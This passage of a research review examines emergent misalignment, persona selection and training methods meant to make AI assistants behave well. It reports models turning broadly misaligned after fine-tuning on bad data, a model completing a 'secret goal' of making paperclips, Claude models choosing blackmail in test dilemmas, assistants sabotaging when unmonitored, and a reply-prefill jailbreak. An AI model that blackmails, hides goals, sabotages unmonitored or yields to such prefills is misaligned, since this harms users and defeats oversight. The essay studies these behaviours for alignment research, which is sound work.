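Developers can use this effect deliberately. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, put an instruction calling for the unwanted behavior in every training example, then removed it for testing. When the instruction was "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the model still learned to write insecure code but showed almost no broader misalignment. An instruction that described code with subtle errors also worked. A placebo with similar wording but no mention of errors didn't work, so the meaning of the instruction matters.

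Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, rewrote requests to ask for the bad behavior, such as code that passes only the test case provided. They suggest choosing the instruction that best elicits the behavior from the model. Conditioning gives a reason for this advice, since an answer is weaker evidence of malice when a well-meaning author would more readily comply with the request.

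Tan and colleagues offer two explanations for why the method works. With the instruction, the examples may no longer imply malicious intent. The instruction may also make the examples less surprising, so training changes the model less. These effects usually occur together, but one can occur without the other. If malicious and well-meaning authors each complied with a request for insecure code only 5% of the time, the code would be surprising but would not be evidence of malice.

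Some results favor the explanation based on surprise. In one experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English. Speaking Spanish doesn't imply bad intentions, so the method doesn't depend on explaining them away. The insecure code result also favors this explanation. If the instruction had fully accounted for the flaws, the model should have stopped writing them once the instruction was removed, but it didn't.

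### Inference or accumulation?

Nadaf contrasts two accounts of emergent misalignment. On the inference account, the model already represents what kind of author it is writing as, and uses this representation on every subject. Bad examples are evidence about the author, so they change the model's answers everywhere. On the accumulation account, training strengthens whatever internal directions make the examples more likely, and some of those directions happen to affect answers to unrelated questions.

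Nadaf first looked for a representation of the author in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any training on bad data. The model processed the same response twice, after one prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and another that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Since the response was identical, the difference in internal states reflected who was supposed to be speaking. For each of four subjects, including code and sports, Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference, which he calls a persona subspace. These subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical and random subspaces would score below 0.001. About 82% of their shared core lay outside a similar core for writing style.

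Nadaf then removed the persona subspace from the model's internal states throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. In a separate test, Nadaf added the subspace to the original model, which had not been fine-tuned on bad advice.

| Condition | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the persona subspace removed | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning with a random subspace removed | 27.5% |
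| Original model with the persona subspace added | up to 45.4% |
| Original model with a random vector added | 0% |

Misalignment rose steadily with the strength of the addition, and at least 98% of the answers stayed coherent. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by about a third, so the subspace seems to matter more for acquiring the behavior than for expressing it.

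These results are strong evidence that misalignment depends on something the model already had, but they don't favor inference over accumulation as clearly as Nadaf concludes. A direction for recklessness would make reckless medical advice more likely, so ordinary training would strengthen it, and it would then make other answers reckless too. Removing the direction would prevent that spread under either account. Removing it also eliminated the behavior the model was supposed to learn, as the measure of how well it gave bad advice on the subject it was trained on fell from 0.902 to zero. That measure and the misalignment rate both come from the same alignment scores, so they were likely to fall together. Nadaf acknowledges that the procedure may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all.

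The educational control provides a more direct test. Nadaf calculated how the first step of training would change the model's preference between misaligned and aligned answers to unrelated questions. In 69% of 75 groups of prompts, insecure code pushed the model harder toward misaligned answers than the same code with an educational request did. But the difference was only about 7% of the push they shared. Ordinary helpful chat pushed slightly harder than insecure code, and a scrambled version of the insecure dataset pushed harder still. Most of the push therefore did not depend on the author's intentions.

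The difference also disappeared in the models' answers. After training, models that had learned from insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those that had learned from the educational version. Betley and colleagues found the opposite in GPT-4o. Emergent misalignment from code is weak in the model tested here, so the comparison may not have been sensitive enough, but it provides no behavioral support for the inference account where that support matters most.

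Another prediction failed. According to Nadaf, the strongest form of the inference account implies a flat direction in the model's weights, along which the model could move from one author to another with almost no effect on its training loss. There was no such direction, and the loss rose about seven times as steeply in a related set of directions as in random ones. This seems a weak objection, because a model that uses its estimate of the author to predict text should make worse predictions when that estimate is changed.

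If training examples are evidence about an author, bad advice on several subjects should also reveal more than the same amount on one. Someone who is wrong about medicine may just know little about medicine, but someone who is also wrong about money, sports and code is more likely to mean harm. Nadaf kept the total amount of bad data fixed and spread it over four subjects. This made misaligned answers more probable than merging four separately trained models did, but the difference was only about a tenth of the total effect and below the threshold set in advance. On a measure that also counts changes in the probability of aligned answers, spreading the data had a smaller effect than merging the models.

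All of this comes from one model with 14 billion parameters. It had been post-trained, so the persona subspace may have come from post-training rather than from predicting human text.

### The misaligned persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues traced the effect in GPT-4o to a handful of features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal states down into features, to find those that became more active after fine-tuning on bad answers. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Adding one of these, the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

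Researchers trained versions of o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, by rewarding them for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it contains much less information than a written example, but the models still became broadly misaligned. Some referred to personas such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy" in their written reasoning. The models wrote the rewarded answers themselves, so there was no other author whose purpose they could have inferred. Taking on a bad persona is one way to earn a reward for bad answers. This suggests that fine-tuning can bring out a type of author without the model inferring why someone wrote the examples.

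Wang and colleagues trained models on advice that was either subtly or obviously wrong, and the subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment. The models may have inferred something about the author's purpose. An author who tells people never to see a doctor may be joking, while one who hides a plausible error in technical detail may want to deceive. But the models trained on obvious errors also gave more absurd answers, which were scored as incoherent instead of misaligned, so the scoring may explain the difference.

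Afonin and colleagues found that bad examples in a prompt can also cause misalignment on other subjects. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that earlier experiments like this presented the harmful text as the assistant's own previous answers, with a blank space for the next one. It argues that how far the misalignment spreads depends on this framing as well as on the harmful content. That makes sense if the model is estimating who will write the next answer, because a speaker's earlier answers are better evidence about that speaker than a harmful document that was looked up and written by someone else.

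The same persona may not explain every case of emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the internal directions associated with misalignment in models trained on different datasets. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%. Nadaf found that three independently trained misaligned models had changed in nearly the same direction, but all three were trained on bad advice, so this agreement may not extend to models trained on insecure code.

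### Is the new persona coherent?

If fine-tuning led a model to write as one malicious author, its answers should be consistent with one another. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. They then described an aligned and a misaligned AI system to each model and asked which it resembled more.

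| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Bad financial, medical or sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The models in the last three rows also failed to identify some of their own answers. When the model trained on insecure code had to pick its own answer from a pair, it was right 97% of the time if its answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time if its answer was harmful.

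Weckauff and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning doesn't produce a single coherent malicious persona. But a model that behaves harmfully and describes itself as innocent may be imitating a deceiver, since someone who hides flaws in code has good reason to claim to be trustworthy. This doesn't explain why the models trained on bad medical advice called themselves misaligned, because an author of dangerous medical advice would have the same reason to seem trustworthy.

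Fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to represent different authors, which *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) calls persona-model collapse. Costa and Vicente had four models answer a moral questionnaire as each of 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the most extreme rating on the scale 73% of the time, compared with 19% before and 48% after training on secure code. It also answered the same question less consistently when playing the same character. If fine-tuning had only made the default author more malicious, it should have hardly affected how the model played characters like the tour guide.

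Most of the models trained on insecure code still rated care and fairness highly, whereas the original models gave them low ratings when playing toxic characters, so the changes don't look like a switch to a villain. In Qwen3-235B, the only model whose internal states Costa and Vicente examined, the states for different characters also varied along fewer directions. They suggest that the toxic persona feature might therefore reflect a failure to keep characters distinct as well as the selection of a bad one. But much of the damage comes from fine-tuning in general. Training on secure code reduced the stability of the answers by 60% on average, compared with 75% for insecure code.

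### Villains in human writing

Models first learn about malicious people from human text, so training them on more text about such people might have the same effect as training them on insecure code. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tested this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They found features that cause misalignment in four open models, then searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated them. Many of these documents were about fictional villains, domination or manipulation.

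They turned some of these documents into answers to suitable requests, keeping the original content and tone, and fine-tuned three models on them. At most 4.6% of a model's answers were misaligned, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. When they instead used new requests and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on the same documents, misalignment reached 10.4%, with under 10% of answers incoherent. Fine-tuning the same model on new answers based on randomly chosen documents produced 4.0% misalignment, so the villainous content contributed. Wang and colleagues also found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was somewhat incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

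The author of a page about a villain is usually a fan, not a villain, so a model that distinguished authors from characters should learn little about its own persona from such a page. This result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that models infer authors from human text. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the role of assistant, and that model-written answers do this more efficiently. Their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the answers' form from that of their wording. A more informative experiment would train on harmful advice that people wrote in earnest to someone who had asked for help.

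### Purpose or type?

Dubiński and colleagues found that giving a reason for insecure code doesn't remove its effect on a model in every context, though it should if models worked out why the author wrote it. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational dataset, which supplies such a reason, gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers framed the same questions as requests for class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, although the prompt said the answer would contain no intentional errors. The rate was only 0.3% for GPT-4o, and it stayed near zero for models trained on secure code.

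How closely a prompt resembles the training data predicts a fine-tuned model's misaligned answers better than the imitated author's goals do. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. When fish dishes made up a fifth of the data, the model gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages from someone bored on a fishing trip and to none from someone bored on a road trip. An author who wanted to poison people would have no reason to treat the two differently.

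When a model learns a behavior under an instruction, the opposite instruction can also bring the behavior back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, using an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without that instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler. With it, they nearly always did, and some also did when told never to adopt unexpected characters. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that negating this kind of instruction often fails to prevent the bad behavior. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring back more of the behavior when their internal representations are closer to that of the original instruction.

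Li and colleagues found a similar pattern without any such instruction. The fine-tuned model gave more harmful answers to questions that were closer to the training data in the original model's internal states. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73. A Bayesian would also expect bad medical advice to reveal less about an author's behavior on distant subjects. But changing the format of the training examples while keeping their content, such as by turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that seemingly minor properties of the data, such as answer length, strongly affected whether misaligned models appeared to recover.

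The clearest sign that models learn a type of author comes from harmless training data. Tan and colleagues found that training on unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, causes some misalignment. Someone who wants to hurt people has no particular reason to recommend recorder music, but a model could have learned that people who express odd tastes are more often contrarians or trolls, and that trolls say harmful things.

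The educational control remains the best evidence that models infer an author's purpose, because the same code had different effects depending on why the user wanted it. A model couldn't have made that distinction by recognizing authors from the code alone, but it could have done so by also using the request, since its training data contain many examples of helpful people writing vulnerable code for students. On present evidence, fine-tuning teaches a model which type of author to imitate in which type of situation. No experiment has yet shown that the model also works out what that author was trying to achieve.

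## Which agent a deployed assistant enacts

Nobody has yet written the Assistant's next reply, so the model's training, its earlier replies and the conversation determine what the Assistant is like.

### The persona selection model

In Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the deployed assistant behaves. On this account, post-training mostly narrows down which persona might be speaking rather than building a new agent.

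If so, any text about the Assistant should count as evidence, even if it contains no example of the behavior. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

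When a model has no further evidence about which character to play, it seems to fall back on stock characters. Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with the thought "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model added "making paperclips". An AI that wants to make paperclips is a standard example in writing about AI takeover, and post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded that goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 likewise referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, as a human author would.

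Critics object that the theory could also have explained the opposite results. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious. If training on such code had left models harmless, defenders could have said that the models correctly inferred a careless author. Defenders reply that the flaws in the training examples look too gratuitous to be mistakes. They also point to results whose opposites would have been harder to explain, such as a model saying the United States has 38 states after training on archaic bird names. The objection still has some force because the theory's predictions depend on how common each type of author is in the training data, which nobody has measured. The evidence would be stronger if defenders predicted experimental results in advance instead of explaining them afterwards.

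### A model's own words as evidence

Claude Opus 4 continued as if the Assistant had written the thought about a secret goal, though the model hadn't written it. Some attacks on chat models work the same way. If an attacker starts the model's reply with "Sure, I'm happy to help", the model tends to comply, even with a harmful request. Both results make sense if the model treats the Assistant's earlier words as evidence about the Assistant.

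This can go wrong when the model wrote those words itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a fast-food assistant that keeps saying cheeseburgers are on the menu, although the customer has corrected it twice. An employee's statement would be good evidence, because the employee has seen the menu. The model is only guessing, so its statement contains no information about the menu. If it updates on that statement as it would on an employee's, it will become more confident in its own guess without any new evidence. The paper calls this self-delusion.

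Suppose a model has learned from equal numbers of transcripts by two clerks. One works in a shop that sells tea and the other in a shop that doesn't, and each describes the stock correctly 90% of the time. A customer asks the model whether the shop sells tea. Nothing so far indicates which shop this is, so the model is equally likely to answer yes or no. It happens to say yes. The customer then remarks that there is no tea on the menu, as 10% of customers do in the tea shop and 80% in the other.

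| How the model treats its own "yes" | Probability of the tea shop after "yes" | After the customer's remark |
|---|---|---|
| As evidence, like a clerk's answer | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| As its own action | 0.50 | 0.11 |

The model that treats its answer as evidence still assigns a probability above one half to being in the tea shop. If it had answered yes three times and counted each answer as new evidence, the customer's remark would lower that probability only to 0.99.

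In symbols, let θ be the hidden fact, a the model's action and o what it observes afterwards. The two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) means that a is an intervention, an action chosen without knowledge of θ. The term P(a | θ) drops out because the action carries no information about θ. The model can still learn from what happens next, such as the customer's remark.

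Ortega and colleagues simulated the effect with five slot machines. The best one paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. They had a model imitate an expert who usually picks the best machine, without telling the model which machine that was. When the model treated its own choices as evidence, it settled on the wrong machine in two of three runs. In one of these it chose the same machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although it won only five times. When it treated its choices as interventions, it tried several machines and was mostly choosing the best one by the end of all three runs.

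The same correction would be a mistake for the Assistant's character. Suppose one clerk is formal and the other chatty. Before the model writes anything, no fact determines which clerk it is. If it ignored its own first sentence, it might write the second in the other clerk's voice. Ortega and colleagues note that an action does settle a hidden variable that comes after it in the causal order. A model should therefore use its earlier words to settle what the Assistant is like, but not what the shop sells. That is hard to learn from ordinary text, where an author's words are good evidence of both.

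Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that avoids self-delusion. The model acts, an expert who has the hidden information shows what they would have done at that point, and training moves the model toward the expert's choice. Recorded text can't provide this signal, because it contains only what followed from the expert's own words. The problem also shrinks when the conversation contains good evidence, so the model's guess hardly matters if the customer pastes the menu into the chat.

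### Recognizing its own text

A model can treat its own words differently only if it can tell them apart from words written by others. G. and Lindsey (2026) report in *From Simulation to Enaction* that post-trained models make this distinction. They measured entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Five post-trained models from different developers answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such difference.

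The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. In OLMo-3 32B, it first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, but only for text in the Assistant's turn. Later preference training extended it to text in other positions. Neither stage trains a model on the consequences of its own actions, so a model can learn to react to its own text without such training.

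Lower entropy doesn't show that a model treats its words as interventions, though, because a model that took its own "yes" as evidence would also become more confident. An experimenter could distinguish the two by putting the same unsupported claim in either the user's turn or the Assistant's and comparing how much each placement changes the model's later answers about the world.

G. and Lindsey also asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and describe it, then report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. When they started the answer with "Haggis is", the model usually detected it. They then replaced the model's internal states for the user's message with those from a request to describe haggis, and the model stopped reporting that someone else had written the opening. They conclude that the model compares the answer with a stored intention. But the new states also contain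 the request itself, so the model may only have checked whether the user had asked about haggis.

Which texts a model claims as its own depends on its current persona. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had a Llama model summarize 30 news articles as each of 22 personas, then asked it, as each persona and as the default Assistant, whether it had written each summary. The Assistant gave an average probability of 0.89 to having written the librarian's summaries and 0.05 to having written the pirate's. Since the same model wrote all the summaries, its answers describe the persona rather than the model.

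The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries as its own with an average probability of 0.97, while the dragon claimed the pirate's with only 0.30. For distinctive personas like these, the best predictor of a claim was how much lower the model's entropy was when it read the text as that persona rather than as the Assistant. Comparing the persona's entropy with the real writer's predicted claims poorly. G. speculates that the model uses Bayes' rule but considers only two authors, the current persona and the Assistant.

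That would explain some odd claims. Suppose the pirate is 20 times as likely as the Assistant to write a particular summary, and the dragon is 1,000 times as likely as the Assistant. If all three are equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the pirate wrote it is 2%, and this rises to 95% if the model leaves out the dragon. But the evidence is only correlational, and a rule based on these measures was only moderately good at predicting the claims of personas it wasn't fitted to (r = 0.47).

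G. also had the model answer a question as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, then process each answer again with the instruction changed to being a helpful assistant. For the first 20 tokens, the text was two to three times as surprising as under the original instruction, but the gap had narrowed by the 80th token. The model therefore adjusts to what the speaker has already said, even when the instruction describes a different speaker. Continuing surface patterns could produce the same adjustment, since a detective's phrases tend to follow other detective phrases.

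### Is the Assistant the only source of goals?

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant's traits fully explain an AI product's behavior, and they describe several views. If those traits did explain it fully, developers would only need to get that persona right.

| View | What might have goals besides the Assistant |
|---|---|
| Operating system | Nothing. The model runs the simulation and has no goals of its own |
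| Router | A simple mechanism that selects which persona speaks |
| Shoggoth, named after a fictional monster | The model itself, which plays the Assistant for alien reasons |
| Actor | Another humanlike persona that is playing the Assistant |
| Author or narrative | An implied author, or a story in which the Assistant is a character |

A router could pursue a goal that no persona has. If post-training rewards a model for keeping users engaged, the model might learn to switch personas whenever a user loses interest, even though none of the personas is trying to hold anyone's attention. On the narrative view, a story can end in a way its characters don't intend, as the one about David's lukewarm reference might. An Assistant that starts with good intentions could therefore still become corrupt as its story continues.

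The behavior of post-trained models outside chats is evidence against the strongest shoggoth view. When Marks and colleagues left out the usual chat formatting and asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats, it continued with the closing lines of a programming notebook, as if the request were text in a file. Such continuations look much like a base model's and show no sign of a persistent goal.

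But the Assistant's preferences sometimes appear where the Assistant isn't speaking. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a probability problem, which Claude likes, and tails meant calculating how to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, leaving the model to predict the user's next word. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pattern held across many versions with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, while the base model usually gave each side about 50%.

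This is a mistaken prediction of what the user would write, since people's coins don't favor tasks that Claude likes. The result counts against the idea that a post-trained model is still a pure predictor of text. On the shoggoth view, the model has acquired the Assistant's preferences. On the narrative view, it has learned to predict stories that go the way the Assistant would like. The operating system view can explain the result as leakage, in which training the Assistant makes its traits more common in everything the model writes. Another possible explanation in the water supply example is that the model just avoided text that leads to harmful content. An experimenter could test this with two harmless tasks, one of which Claude likes much more.

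Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, may weaken the whole account. Networks have learned to play Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games, so this kind of training can produce goal-directed behavior without a persona. Marks and colleagues argue that a language model is more likely to adapt the personas it already has, because that is an easy way to do well in training. They accept that this may change as post-training grows. Some critics expect long training on difficult tasks to distort the Assistant gradually. Useful steps such as acquiring resources could become goals in themselves, and the meaning of a trait like honesty could shift until it no longer interferes with completing the tasks. The resulting agent might still be derived from the Assistant but resemble nobody in the training text.

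Marks and colleagues say they did not find the account less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is an impression rather than a measurement. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports that by August 2026 some developers were using about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

### Choosing the agent through training data

If models learn what an AI assistant is like from text about AI, developers could change that text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. One used ordinary data, and another used data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two used ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The researchers then told each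 base model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between an aligned and a misaligned action.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random choices would be misaligned 50% of the time, so the 51% is little evidence that the model had learned to act as a villain. The documents about aligned AI had a much clearer effect, which also carried over to situations they didn't cover, although the same model wrote all the questions in the same format. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on those documents made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for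 the model trained on ordinary data.

The model may have learned what AI assistants value, or only that they pick the more responsible-sounding option. The documents also explained why the AI rejected the alternative, but Tice and colleagues didn't test the same documents without those explanations.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tries to give the model the right persona instead of descriptions of one. The researchers added short first-person comments to about 10% of the pretraining documents. In each comment, a persona responds to the text so far based on a written set of values, called a constitution. They then post-trained the model on dialogues in the same voice. In a model with 3 billion parameters, this reduced misaligned choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas by about 18 percentage points. In a smaller model trained on less text, the reduction was only about 2 points.

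Adding the comments only near the end of pretraining did not improve choices in the dilemmas, but Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their documents from the last 10% of training. Their documents described AI systems in situations like those in the test, and such material may be easier to learn late than general values.

The comments helped with the dilemmas only when the post-training dialogues matched the persona, which suggests that the model has to connect the Assistant with a persona it already has. To test this, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model had then seen the missing articles only in pretraining, but it still cited them at 21% of its normal rate. The ordinary model, which had no way to learn about them, never cited them. In the smaller model, rewriting the comments in the third person removed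 most of their effect on how well the model followed the constitution. At least at that size, the model seems to learn something from a persona's own words that it doesn't learn from a description.

### Training on reasons

Anthropic has tested whether explaining good behavior works better than demonstrating it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 took a harmful action, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas where doing so would help it reach a goal. The researchers then trained the model in several ways.

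| Additional training | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | about 3% |
| The same with reasoning, and nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The advice data had only 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the larger set of dilemmas, and its situations were much less like the test. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misaligned behavior. The advice had to explain why one course of action was better than another, so the result suggests that training on reasons carries over to new situations better than training on examples.

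But including reasons wasn't enough. The researchers had Claude write each piece of advice under an instruction to follow its constitution, then rewrite it to fit the constitution more closely. Without the rewriting, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, so the content and quality of the advice must matter a great deal. The difference between training with and without reasoning may therefore come partly from better answers in general.

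Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories described the characters' reasons as well as their actions. In the best case, this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training focused on avoiding harm, so it doesn't test critics' concerns about large-scale training on other tasks.

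Some results suggest that a model can learn about Claude without always writing as Claude. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a dilemma when the AI in the scenario had a different name. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Training on a description of a character may improve a model's ability to describe that character more than its ability to speak as that character.

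Lindsey (2026), who also helped develop the persona selection model, is less optimistic about Anthropic's experience. *Interpretability team priorities update* reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the successes Kutasov and colleagues report, since they too found that training on dilemmas close to the test improved the test score without a matching improvement elsewhere.

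If models rely on direct recognition, we should expect training to have narrow effects. Such a model learns which type of assistant speaks in which type of situation, so developers have to cover many situations. A new name or an unfamiliar task could bring out a different type of assistant. An inverse planner would instead infer a goal from the examples and work out what that goal requires in a new situation. The reasons given in training would affect it more, because different goals can lead to the same action.

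Suppose an assistant refuses to sabotage a rival system, either because it cares about honesty or because it fears being caught. If the two motives are equally likely beforehand and equally likely to lead to refusal, the refusal doesn't favor either. Now suppose the assistant also explains that sabotage would be dishonest, as 80% of honest assistants and 10% of fearful ones would (these numbers, and those below, are invented). The probability that it is honest rises from 50% to 89%. If honest assistants commit sabotage 5% of the time when no one is monitoring, and fearful ones 60%, the predicted rate of sabotage without monitoring falls from 33% to 11%.

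A model that uses direct recognition could also benefit from the explanation, because people who talk about honesty tend to behave honestly. To separate the two accounts, an experimenter would need to vary the reason and keep the action the same. Suppose two models train on examples of an assistant refusing to send out a client's report, and the examples differ only in the reason given. One model sees the assistant say that the client hasn't agreed to share the report, and the other sees it say that the report contains errors. Both are then tested on a case where the client has agreed but the errors remain. A planner trained on the first reason should send the report, and one trained on the second should still refuse. If both models refused, they would have learned that this type of assistant withholds reports. Kutasov and colleagues did part of this. They generated several sets of training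 answers under instructions that stressed different values, such as honesty or deference to people, and kept only answers in which the assistant declined the harmful action. But they compared only how often the resulting models took harmful actions, which doesn't show whether the models would act differently where those values conflict.
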